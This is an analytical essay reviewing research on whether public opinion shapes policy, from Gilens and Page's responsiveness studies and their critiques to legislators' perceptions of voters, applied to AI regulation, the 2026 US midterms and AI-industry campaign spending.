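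To test whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages and correlations as the real one. In each, the views of the poor and the affluent had equal influence on whether a policy was adopted, with a coefficient of 0.164 for each group. Like Gilens, Enns then kept only the policies with a gap between the two groups' views and estimated responsiveness to each group separately. The typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. Gilens would therefore have found that the poor had no influence even if they had as much as the affluent.

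The false result disappears if the model accounts for the bonus by including a variable for which group supported each policy more. On the same 723 real policies, the estimates are then 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. Discarding policies until the two sets cover the same range of support also makes the estimates similar.

Other findings from this method should have raised doubts about it. Researchers who looked only at policies on which men and women differed found that women's views had no effect on federal policy, or even a negative one. Enns applied the method to political parties and found no sign that policy responded to Democrats or independents. It's hard to believe that Congress ignored women, Democrats and independents for two decades, since together they made up most of its voters.

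### Why the corrected figures don't show equality

The estimates for the poor and the affluent can be as close as 0.33 and 0.31 even when only one group has influence, so they don't prove that the two have equal influence. Enns showed this with more simulations. When only the affluent had influence, the corrected method still gave 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When only the poor had influence, both estimates were 0.31. The two groups' views are so similar, even on policies with a preference gap, that each group gets credit for the other's influence.

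The six invented policies have the same problem. Several different rules would give exactly the chances in the table:

| What policymakers do | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| Heed the poor | 0.1 + 0.005 × poor, + 0.3 if the affluent are keener |
| Heed both equally | 0.15 + 0.0025 × poor + 0.0025 × affluent, + 0.2 if the affluent are keener |
| Heed the affluent | 0.2 + 0.005 × affluent, + 0.1 if the affluent are keener |
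| Heed the affluent and lean against the poor | 0.25 + 0.0075 × affluent − 0.0025 × poor |

The match is perfect only because the invented gap is always 20 points. Real gaps vary, so researchers could in principle tell such rules apart, but Enns concludes that the groups' views in Gilens's data are too highly correlated to allow this.

The last rule has no bonus, so what looked like a separate advantage for certain policies could simply be the influence of the affluent. This also affects how we read Enns's main simulation. The poor and the affluent have the same coefficient in it, but policies still do better when the affluent are more supportive, so a skeptic could fairly question whether it represents equal influence.

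The statistician Andrew Gelman raised much the same doubt in an exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (Gelman 2026). He wrote that a higher chance of adoption for policies the affluent prefer "sounds pretty close to the general understanding" of Gilens's work, and asked whether the political conclusion had really changed. Enns replied that it had, because people had taken the claim of zero influence literally, and that the higher chance of adoption may not benefit the affluent anyway. In 1986, for instance, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. The model predicts a higher chance of adoption for the cut because support was greater among the affluent, even though 83 percent of them did not support it.

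The bonus can hurt the poor without helping the affluent, though Enns is right that this would be an odd sort of privilege. In another pair of his examples, 81 percent of the affluent and 52 percent of the poor supported ending a tax penalty on married couples, while 81 percent of the affluent and 94 percent of the poor supported aid for students who couldn't afford college. The affluent liked both equally and the poor much preferred the student aid, yet in the model, the tax change has the better chance. If that pattern is general, policy tilts away from the poor, whatever the cause.

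The cause could be something other than income. Enns suggests that organized interests, the very rich or politicians themselves might favor the same policies that the affluent like more than other income groups do. Enns also doubts that lawmakers compare support between income groups, since they rarely have such data and would more naturally look for policies with broad support.

The 2014 article also covered policies without a preference gap, so its correction for survey error is a bigger weakness than Simpson's paradox. If a question's wording pushes all respondents toward "yes," middle-income and affluent respondents will look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated how much of the similarity came from such shared errors, which lowered the correlation between the two groups from 0.94 to 0.78, and their results depend on that estimate. Enns argues that they almost certainly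 overestimated the shared error, and that nobody can know its true size. Branham and colleagues also question whether the correlation reflects shared errors or just shared opinions.

The simulations support only the conclusion that researchers can't tell from Gilens's data whether policy ignores the poor and the middle class. Some of the reception has overstated this. Strength In Numbers, a podcast that interviewed Enns, introduced the famous paper as apparently "fatally flawed" and suggested that democracy might be working better than people think. Enns, who co-founded a polling company, has published the data and code, so other researchers can check the results.

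### The public as a whole against interest groups

Since the income groups can't be told apart, Enns combined them and compared the general public with organized interests. This comparison is more promising because the two often want different things. The public's views had a correlation of −0.07 with business groups' positions and 0.13 with those of mass-based groups.

Enns put each group's position on a scale from 0, the lowest value in the data, to 1, the highest. The estimates were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. Moving the public from 0 to 1, with the other groups unchanged, multiplies the odds that a policy is adopted by about 22 (e to the power of 3.11). The same move multiplies the odds by about 11 for business groups and 3 for mass-based groups. The positions of the public and business groups both clearly predict what the government does,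 but the difference between their estimates could be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the public has more influence.

The result contradicts the view that the public makes no difference. But the general public includes the affluent, and its views correlate with theirs at 0.95. Because the model has one variable for the whole public, it would show strong responsiveness to the public even if lawmakers listened only to the top tenth and to business. Elites might also have persuaded the public beforehand. The finding that business has influence is more robust because it appears in both this model and Gilens and Page's, although both use the same data.

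The very rich are missing from all of these models. Gilens and Page thought using the 90th percentile as a stand-in for the truly wealthy would make them underestimate that group's influence. They cited a survey in which the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated with those of the top 10 percent at 0.91, but with those of the average respondent at only 0.69. Enns doesn't accept the stand-in and thinks billionaires and the largest companies may work against the interests of everyone else, including families at the 90th percentile. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th and the 100th percentile. That seems likely, but it is a judgment from general knowledge of politics, and Gilens's dataset can't test it.

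### Parties as an alternative explanation

If both parties served the rich, it would make little difference which one voters elected. In *Oligarchy or Class War?*, Grossmann and Isaac tested whether both parties do by adding party leaders' positions to Gilens's data. They also added 26 advocacy groups and similar organizations, because Gilens had included only 3 of the 25 advocacy groups that policy historians considered most influential, and no environmental or civil rights groups.

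Democratic leaders were more likely to support a proposal as middle-class support for it rose, and they tended to side with advocacy groups against business. Republican leaders sided with business, and on economic policy they also sided with the affluent. When Republican leaders went from complete opposition to complete support, the estimated chance of adoption rose from 42 to 64 percent. The same shift raised it from 48 to 57 percent for Democratic leaders and from 43 to 62 percent for business groups.

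In Grossmann and Isaac's interpretation, the parties fight for different groups and often block each other, so popular economic proposals fail even without an agreement among politicians to serve the rich. This explains only part of the pattern, because affluent opinion still predicted adoption after they included the parties in the analysis. Its effect was concentrated in foreign policy, while middle-class opinion had the larger estimated effect on economic policy.

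That may help explain the bonus in Enns's analysis. More than half of the foreign policy proposals passed, compared with fewer than 30 percent of the others. If affluent people were generally more supportive of foreign policy proposals, the proposals they favored would pass more often even if nobody in government paid attention to income. Grossmann and Isaac don't test this, and they use Gilens's correction for survey error, so their comparisons between income groups are open to the same doubts as the original. Those doubts apply less to their findings about parties and business.

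### Evidence from Europe

Researchers who applied similar methods to Europe also found that policy favored the affluent. Elkjær and Iversen think this is hard to reconcile with what European governments do. If the affluent had dominated for decades, policy should have moved toward what they want, but social spending equals almost a third of Western Europe's economic output. Across 21 advanced democracies, it rose from about 18 percent of output in 1980 to about 25 percent in 2016.

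Elkjær and Iversen's explanation begins with the survey questions, which usually ask whether people want *more* or *less* spending than now. They simulated a country where the poor want the government to spend 50 percent of national output, the middle class 30 percent and the rich 10 percent. The government spends 30 percent on average, as the middle class wants, but more in recessions and less in booms. The simulation assumes that the rich follow economic policy more closely and so are more likely to want extra spending in a recession. Year-to-year changes in spending therefore match changes in what the rich want. When Elkjær and Iversen ran the usual analysis on these data, only the rich appeared to have influence, even though the simulated government was designed to follow the middle class.

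They present this as one plausible scenario and don't claim that it describes the real world. It shows that responsiveness to changes can be misleading about who gets the level of policy they want. They also studied who gains and loses from taxes and spending, and concluded that middle-class power had stayed remarkably stable even as inequality rose. They found that the rich had little influence on redistribution except through taking part in governing coalitions.

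Their evidence is about government budgets, where the middle class has an obvious stake and many votes. It may not apply to industry regulation, where the benefits to each voter are small and hard to see.

The wider literature is divided. The essay *No, capitalist liberal democracies* accepts that a responsiveness gap exists and that many studies besides Gilens and Page's have found one, but notes that others disagree. The number of studies is a poor guide, though, because several of them used preference gaps. Enns cites Elkjær and Klitgaard's 2024 review among works suggesting that the answer depends on factors such as the policy and the party in power, and that policy sometimes matches the preferences of the middle or even the poor more closely. He also cites a study that avoids some of the problems with polls by using actual votes. It compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues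 with how the state's richest and poorest neighborhoods voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer people had less representation.

### What follows for AI

None of these datasets covers AI, so Gilens and Page's study isn't proof that public opinion can't affect AI regulation. Their most quoted finding was uncertain even for the policies they studied.

A study of AI policy that compared income groups would also have trouble finding enough disagreement between them. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, well-off professionals put somewhat less weight on safety than other people, but more on having governments write the rules. Many AI bills would probably get majorities from rich and poor alike, so their success or failure would provide little evidence of either group's influence. Comparing the public with AI companies would be more useful, because the companies'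 positions are often on record and sometimes opposed to the public's.

The bias toward the status quo probably matters more for AI than any gap between income groups. In Gilens and Page's data, most of the interest groups involved opposed the proposed change in 55 percent of cases and favored it in 36 percent. Where the law has few rules on AI, companies that want to keep it that way only have to stop bills from passing. If AI bills fared like the policies in the data, one with 80 percent support would have a less than even chance of adoption within four years, so its failure would be weak evidence that companies or billionaires had killed it. The same bias works against companies that want federal preemption of state AI laws, because preemption requires Congress to act.

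Polls also leave out much of AI policy. The proposals Gilens studied included some that Congress did not seriously consider, but all were prominent enough for a pollster to ask about. Gilens and Page suspected that business does even better on narrow matters that hardly appear in their data, such as a tax break for one or two companies. The AI equivalents are technical standards and exemptions, where Culpepper's theory also predicts that companies will do well. If so, a study limited to the questions in AI polls would underestimate companies' influence.

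Researchers need other methods to study the very rich people who own or run AI companies. Enns recommends tracing campaign donations to legislators' behavior, experiments with officials and detailed case studies. These would also give answers sooner. A researcher who copied Gilens's design would have to wait until late 2030 to learn which AI proposals from fall 2026 polls had failed.

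## How lawmakers learn what the public thinks

National polls on AI reveal little about opinion in a single district, so lawmakers also rely on letters, calls, social media, lobbyists, donors, official consultations and their impressions of the people they meet.

Only about 21 percent of US adults told Ohio State University's IDEA (2025), a research institute on democracy, that they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year. People tend to overstate their civic activity, and other estimates range from 8 to 15 percent. Congressional offices now use AI to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so software may affect which complaints about AI a member sees.

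### From public attention to congressional attention

In Schiff's study of Twitter from 2017 to 2019, public attention to AI predicted congressional attention. Schiff also tested whether this link depends on the issue frame, meaning the aspect of AI that a message stresses. Schiff used keyword lists to find three frames in the messages: innovation (such as growth and productivity), ethics (such as bias, transparency and human rights) and competition (mostly with China). The study used articles in *The New York Times* to represent the news media.

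To see who leads and who follows, Schiff used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each group's attention from what all the groups did in earlier weeks. The equation for Congress has this form:

Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Pₜ₋₁ + c₂Pₜ₋₂ + d₁Nₜ₋₁ + d₂Nₜ₋₂ + error

C, P and N are the numbers of messages or articles about AI from Congress, the public and the newspaper, and t is the week. The b terms account for momentum, since members who discussed AI last week will probably discuss it this week too. If the c terms still improve the prediction, public attention helps to forecast how much Congress will discuss AI next. Researchers use matching equations for the public and the newspaper to test whether influence runs the other way. A surge in one week affects the next week, which affects the week after, so individual coefficients are hard to interpret. Researchers instead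 simulate a surge and add up the extra messages that follow.

Public attention to AI seemed to influence congressional attention, accounting for about 9 to 10 percent of its variation, while a surge in congressional attention had no clear effect on the public. The same pattern held when AI was framed in terms of innovation, but not ethics or competition.

Schiff also used a simpler model that compares messages within the same week. The table shows how far congressional attention rose above its average when public attention was one standard deviation higher, as in an unusually busy week.

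| Frame | Rise in congressional messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Same-week figures can't show who moved first, but both methods point to the same frames. The result is less clear for ethics than for competition because Congress averaged only about two ethics messages a week. With so few, the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect for innovation.

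The share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the share of the public's messages that did so rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress probably heard about ethics from others, such as researchers, campaign groups or journalists. Schiff warns that people who post about AI on social media probably differ from those who specialize in its ethics. People who post also differ from the population that pollsters survey, so the study can't show that Congress ignored most Americans' ethical concerns.

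An earlier study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress, though more attentive groups had a modest influence. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, describes a similar pattern in the states. Its researchers classified more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 and found that state legislators responded to the concerns of their constituents, especially partisans who follow state politics closely, and to members of Congress. They did not find that presidents or national news outlets had a substantial effect.

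All of these data were collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when far fewer people had used AI or had an opinion about it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which studies Sweden in the ChatGPT era, notes that research on how AI gets onto political agendas is still limited. The relationship could be stronger now that voters have more to say about AI, or weaker because companies and campaign groups also say more.

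### Stories and expert facts

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment in which the researchers and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or basic background on the think tank. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar.

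Stories did at least as well as expert information, raising engagement by 34 percent over the basic email, compared with 28 percent for expert information. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of offices had responded to the basic email, about 13 percent would have responded to an email with either a story or expert information.

Emails about ethics did as well as those about economics and competition in both parties. So politicians' lack of interest in ethics probably doesn't by itself explain why public messages about it didn't predict congressional attention in the Twitter study. Only about 5 percent of the public messages in that study mentioned ethics, which may have been too few for politicians to notice.

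Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most.

An aide may have clicked the link out of curiosity, and a legislator could attend the webinar and then oppose every AI rule it discussed, so the clicks don't show that legislators would vote for a bill. The emails also came from a think tank and did not tell legislators what their voters wanted. The experiment is better evidence of how advocates get legislators' attention than of how legislators learn what the public thinks. A company can send a moving story about a patient whom AI helped as easily as a campaign group can send one about a wrongful arrest.

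### Giving legislators a poll of their district

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested how legislators vote when they learn what their constituents want. In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special summer session on spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate. The researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent half the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than those who did not. Because the recipients were chosen at random, existing differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. At least some legislators had apparently been voting against their districts because they didn't know what people there thought.

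However, legislators who received the results may have shared them with colleagues who had not. If those colleagues also changed their votes, comparing the two groups would underestimate the effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) reanalyzed the votes to account for this and estimated a total effect twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. But the analysis contained a coding error that treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. After Coppock corrected it in 2016, the evidence was too weak to conclude that secondhand information had changed anyone's vote, so the larger estimate no longer held. The correction did not affect Butler and Nickerson's original finding.

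*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports two later experiments with much less encouraging results. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard showing constituent opinion on eight issues, including abortion, background checks for gun buyers and the minimum wage. The dashboard was based on a large national survey from 2016. Only 11 percent opened it in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

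In the first experiment, each legislator could see opinion figures for four of the eight issues, either for their district or, as a placebo, only for a broad region of the country. A separate researcher later asked them to estimate district opinion on all eight. Their estimates were off by about 18 percentage points on average, whether they had seen district figures on an issue or no figures at all. But only 22 percent of those who had opened the dashboard, fewer than 60 people, answered these questions, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It provides stronger evidence that few legislators looked at the figures at all.

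The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. New Mexico's legislators were about to vote on a temporary measure that few people had thought about, and they were sent a new survey on it without having to seek it out. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to read about abortion and guns, issues on which their parties had firm positions and they had probably already made up their minds. They may also have cared more about the views of activists and donors than about those of the average constituent. Finally, Butler and Nickerson looked at real votes, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators what they believed and how they would vote.

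A legislator with no settled view on an AI bill, such as one requiring insurers to test their pricing software for bias, might welcome a survey of the district and follow it. If the parties come to treat AI regulation as they treat gun control, legislators may not read such a survey.

### What politicians get wrong about voters

Legislators have a lot of room to improve at judging public opinion. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 American politicians' estimates of their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state politicians from both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies.

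Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, gives two reasons why politicians might misjudge voters. First, they hear more from some people than from others. Policymakers come disproportionately from affluent backgrounds, and the people they know affect their picture of everyone else. Second, they tend to assume that other people share their views, which is called social projection. For example, a legislator who thinks strict AI rules would be foolish may assume that most voters agree.

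These reasons don't always produce a conservative bias. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, the researcher Alex Furnas discusses newer work in which elites again projected their own opinions onto the public. That work gave less support to the idea that elites generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

If politicians of both parties think voters are more conservative than voters really are, they will probably underestimate support for AI regulation. If politicians mainly assume that voters share their own views, those who favor regulation will overestimate support for it, and those who oppose it will underestimate it. None of these studies asked politicians to estimate public opinion on AI. A survey that did would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out which explanation is right for AI.

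### Votes that go against the district

Better information would not help much if legislators knowingly vote against their districts. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) studies why legislators' votes differ from their district's majority, using state laws that ended in a referendum. Legislators matched the majority 66 percent of the time, and their own ideology was by far the best predictor of a match.

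Matsusaka used ideology scores based on legislators' records and classified laws with clearly partisan support as progressive or conservative. Legislators voted with their district's majority 92.9 percent of the time when their ideology matched the majority's position on a law, but only 27.9 percent of the time when the two conflicted.

Ideology scores can be misleading because a legislator's record partly reflects what voters wanted in the past. To address this, Matsusaka also compared the same legislator's votes on different laws. Legislators were still about 64 percentage points more likely to vote with district opinion when it agreed with their own ideology.

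District opinion also affected how legislators voted. A legislator ideologically opposed to a law had about a 20 percent chance of voting for it when 40 percent of the district supported it, and a 50 percent chance when 60 percent did. But a legislator ideologically in favor of the law had a 78 percent chance of voting for it even when only 40 percent of the district supported it.

Few of the mismatches seem to result from legislators misreading their districts. Such mistakes should occur mostly where opinion is evenly divided, but legislators also voted against large majorities in their districts. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law on wolf hunting that overrode a ban voters had approved less than four years earlier. Every legislator could look up how their district had voted on the ban, but only about half of the votes on the law matched district opinion. Voters then rejected the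 law in 29 of the 40 House districts.

Fear of losing the next election did not seem to matter much either. Legislators in close districts were no more likely to vote with majority opinion than those in safe ones, and term-limited legislators in their last term behaved about the same as others. Votes matched majority opinion 17 percentage points more often on laws that made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws the paper did not cover. But when Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislator, the gap shrank to about 5 points, which could be due to chance. This is at best weak evidence that public attention makes politicians follow public opinion.

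Legislators still agree with their districts more often than not because voters tend to elect people who share their general outlook. They are more likely to disagree when voters depart from that outlook on a particular law, as when Republican districts favor a higher minimum wage. AI regulation may be another example. Around 6 in 10 Republicans told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted more of it, but a Republican legislator who distrusts regulation in general may vote against it anyway. Legislators may be more flexible, though, on an issue their party hasn't yet taken a position on.

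### Comparing survey answers with votes

Most studies of representation use surveys instead of referendums, often asking people how they would vote on a real bill. Hill and Huber (2019) argue in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call “Votes”* that answering such a question differs from voting in a legislature. Legislators know who supports a bill, what it would cost and how it fits into a larger bargain, while survey respondents may be hearing of it for the first time.

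Hill and Huber ran three experiments with more than 9,000 people. Some respondents saw only a description of a bill or a Supreme Court case. Depending on the experiment, others also learned how each party had voted, the overall margin in Congress or the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate. Each kind of information made people's positions on bills less centrist and closer to the votes of their own party's legislators. Studies that find legislators far more extreme than their voters may therefore partly reflect how little the voters knew about the bills.

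Hill and Huber found evidence that people who learned how their party voted weren't just copying that vote, which would have made their "informed" answers the politicians' opinions. The party votes had less effect on people who felt confident about judging policy in that area, and the budget estimate changed answers although it didn't include party positions. Some copying could still have occurred, and it's hard to say whether a preference that depends on a party's vote is more genuine than one formed without knowing how the party voted.

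Polls on AI leave out most of a bill's details. If a senator votes against a popular bill on safety testing, a poll alone can't show whether the senator defied the voters or objected to a detail that they would also have disliked. Referendums partly avoid this problem because people vote on an actual law after hearing a campaign. Matsusaka notes that early polls on ballot measures predict the final vote poorly. But referendums cover few policies, and many people don't vote in them.

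### What officials think about AI

Legislators' own views on AI matter if ideology guides their votes and they project their opinions onto voters. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

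The parties differed more on how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. The parties also differed on whom to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did and were somewhat more inclined to seek the public's views, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, international bodies and academics. On ethical questions, both parties ranked academics second on average out of seven groups.

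Jacobson and colleagues also examined who spoke at hearings on AI bills. When Colorado considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents were among those who opposed it or wanted major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favor, and no academics appeared. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. The bills differed in other ways, so the academics' support may not explain those votes. But legislators who relied on the insurance hearing would have heard mostly what organized groups said the public needed.

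Local officials' views changed quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

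The public was also becoming more worried about AI in this period. Officials could have been following their constituents or reacting to ChatGPT, which they had just seen for themselves. Two surveys a year apart aren't enough to separate these explanations. Large majorities of officials supported some policies, including stricter data privacy rules (80 percent) and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72 percent). A narrower majority (52 percent) wanted audits of hiring software. Most opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a response to AI.

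Fifty-two percent of these officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, compared with 30 percent who would. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports critics' view that politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing if they don't use it. Congressional aides often do use it. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey in which 77 percent of aides to Republicans and 96 percent of aides to Democrats said that government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 percent of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules. HillFaith reports that support for this combination was almost identical among the two parties'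 aides, at a time when President Trump was pushing to keep states from regulating AI.

Officials who want more regulation still need enough colleagues or the government to agree. In September 2026, more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Andy Burnham's government to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government rejected the idea as the wrong approach. The signers were a small, self-selected share of the two houses, so their number doesn't show what most British lawmakers think.

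## Elections, campaign money and AI legislation

If legislators vote mostly by their own ideology, as Matsusaka found in American states, voters may achieve more by replacing legislators than by telling them what they want. Elections can also influence the lawmakers who stay, if fear of losing makes them drop unpopular positions. But a donor group that can spend millions against a candidate makes some positions risky to hold, whatever voters think of them.

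Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. They gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Many of their candidates had campaigned against data centers, the large computing facilities that AI companies depend on. Groups funded by AI companies and investors had spent tens of millions of dollars. Whether AI affected the result is much less clear.

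### How much AI mattered to voters

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the reasons for people's votes. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, as Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

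Other surveys seem to give conflicting results on how much AI matters to voters. Only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue in an October NBC News poll (Reason's *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). About 4 in 10 voters named the economy and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Yet in exit polls, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

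Most of the difference is probably because the polls asked different questions. The 1 and 3 percent figures come from polls that asked what mattered most, while the exit poll let people call several things major factors. Someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill could choose the cost of living in the first kind of poll and still call data centers a major factor in the second. Exit poll respondents could also add an issue without giving up another.

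Neither kind of question shows how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had taken other positions on AI. Most self-identified Republicans told the exit pollsters that they opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

### How a minor issue can still move candidates

A small group of voters can decide a very close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district, and 1 percent of them, or 3,000, choose entirely by the candidates' positions on AI. If 80 percent of this group want stricter rules and only one candidate offers them, that candidate gets 2,400 of their votes and the opponent gets 600. That 1,800-vote difference is 0.6 percent of the total, too small to change the outcome of most races.

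Changing position also carries little political risk when opinion is lopsided. A candidate who turns against data centers will annoy the industry but few voters, since hardly anyone votes for a candidate because they support data centers. And candidates can't be sure that an issue will stay minor, because an opponent may spend heavily on ads that connect it to something people already care about, such as their bills.

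Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes. The adviser took this as a sign of public resistance but had not seen either governor's private polling. In Congress, the Ohio Republican senator Jon Husted sponsored a late bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) recounts. Shapiro won, while Abbott and Husted lost. Husted's opponent had run ads claiming that he had given away $2.5 billion to data center companies.

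### Did supporting AI cost lawmakers their seats?

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election, 13 were boosters, and the magazine concluded that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose.

We can't conclude that without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 87 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, then 13 out of 15 is what we'd expect if AI had no effect. A fair test would compare boosters and skeptics from the same party defending similarly competitive districts.

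Evidence is mixed on whether campaigning against data centers helped Democrats. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that nearly all candidates had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used the issue most in conservative areas, where it appealed to Republicans but a Democrat would usually struggle.

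Voters seemed to prefer Democrats on AI. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power wanted such a result, but Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also described a significant Democratic advantage on AI in September. However, Republicans were unpopular on nearly everything in 2026, and a party that leads on most issues will lead on AI as well, even if AI changes no votes. An experiment that randomly varied an invented candidate's position on AI, as Lundgren and Tallberg did with proposed rules, would be better evidence than these polls.

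The change of majority matters for AI policy even if voters were thinking about grocery prices rather than AI, but how much it matters depends on the subject. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's scale and Democrats averaged 1.97. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, so replacing Republicans with Democrats may do little to change Congress's views on those subjects.

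### Two camps of AI donors

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by Election Day, Molly White calculated in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026).

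Most of the money belongs to two networks that want different laws. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Public First started some months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

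So the AI industry was not one organized interest in 2026. A study comparing the public's wishes with the industry's would have to decide which company to count. If Public First succeeded, both an AI company and the majority that wants more regulation would get what they wanted.

Both networks spent the most on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He ran in the June Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

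Leading the Future could count this as a win, but Stan points out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The network defeated Bores without getting a friendlier politician, and its opponents spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A losing candidate has reason to say so, but the race did give a state safety law far more publicity than such laws usually get.

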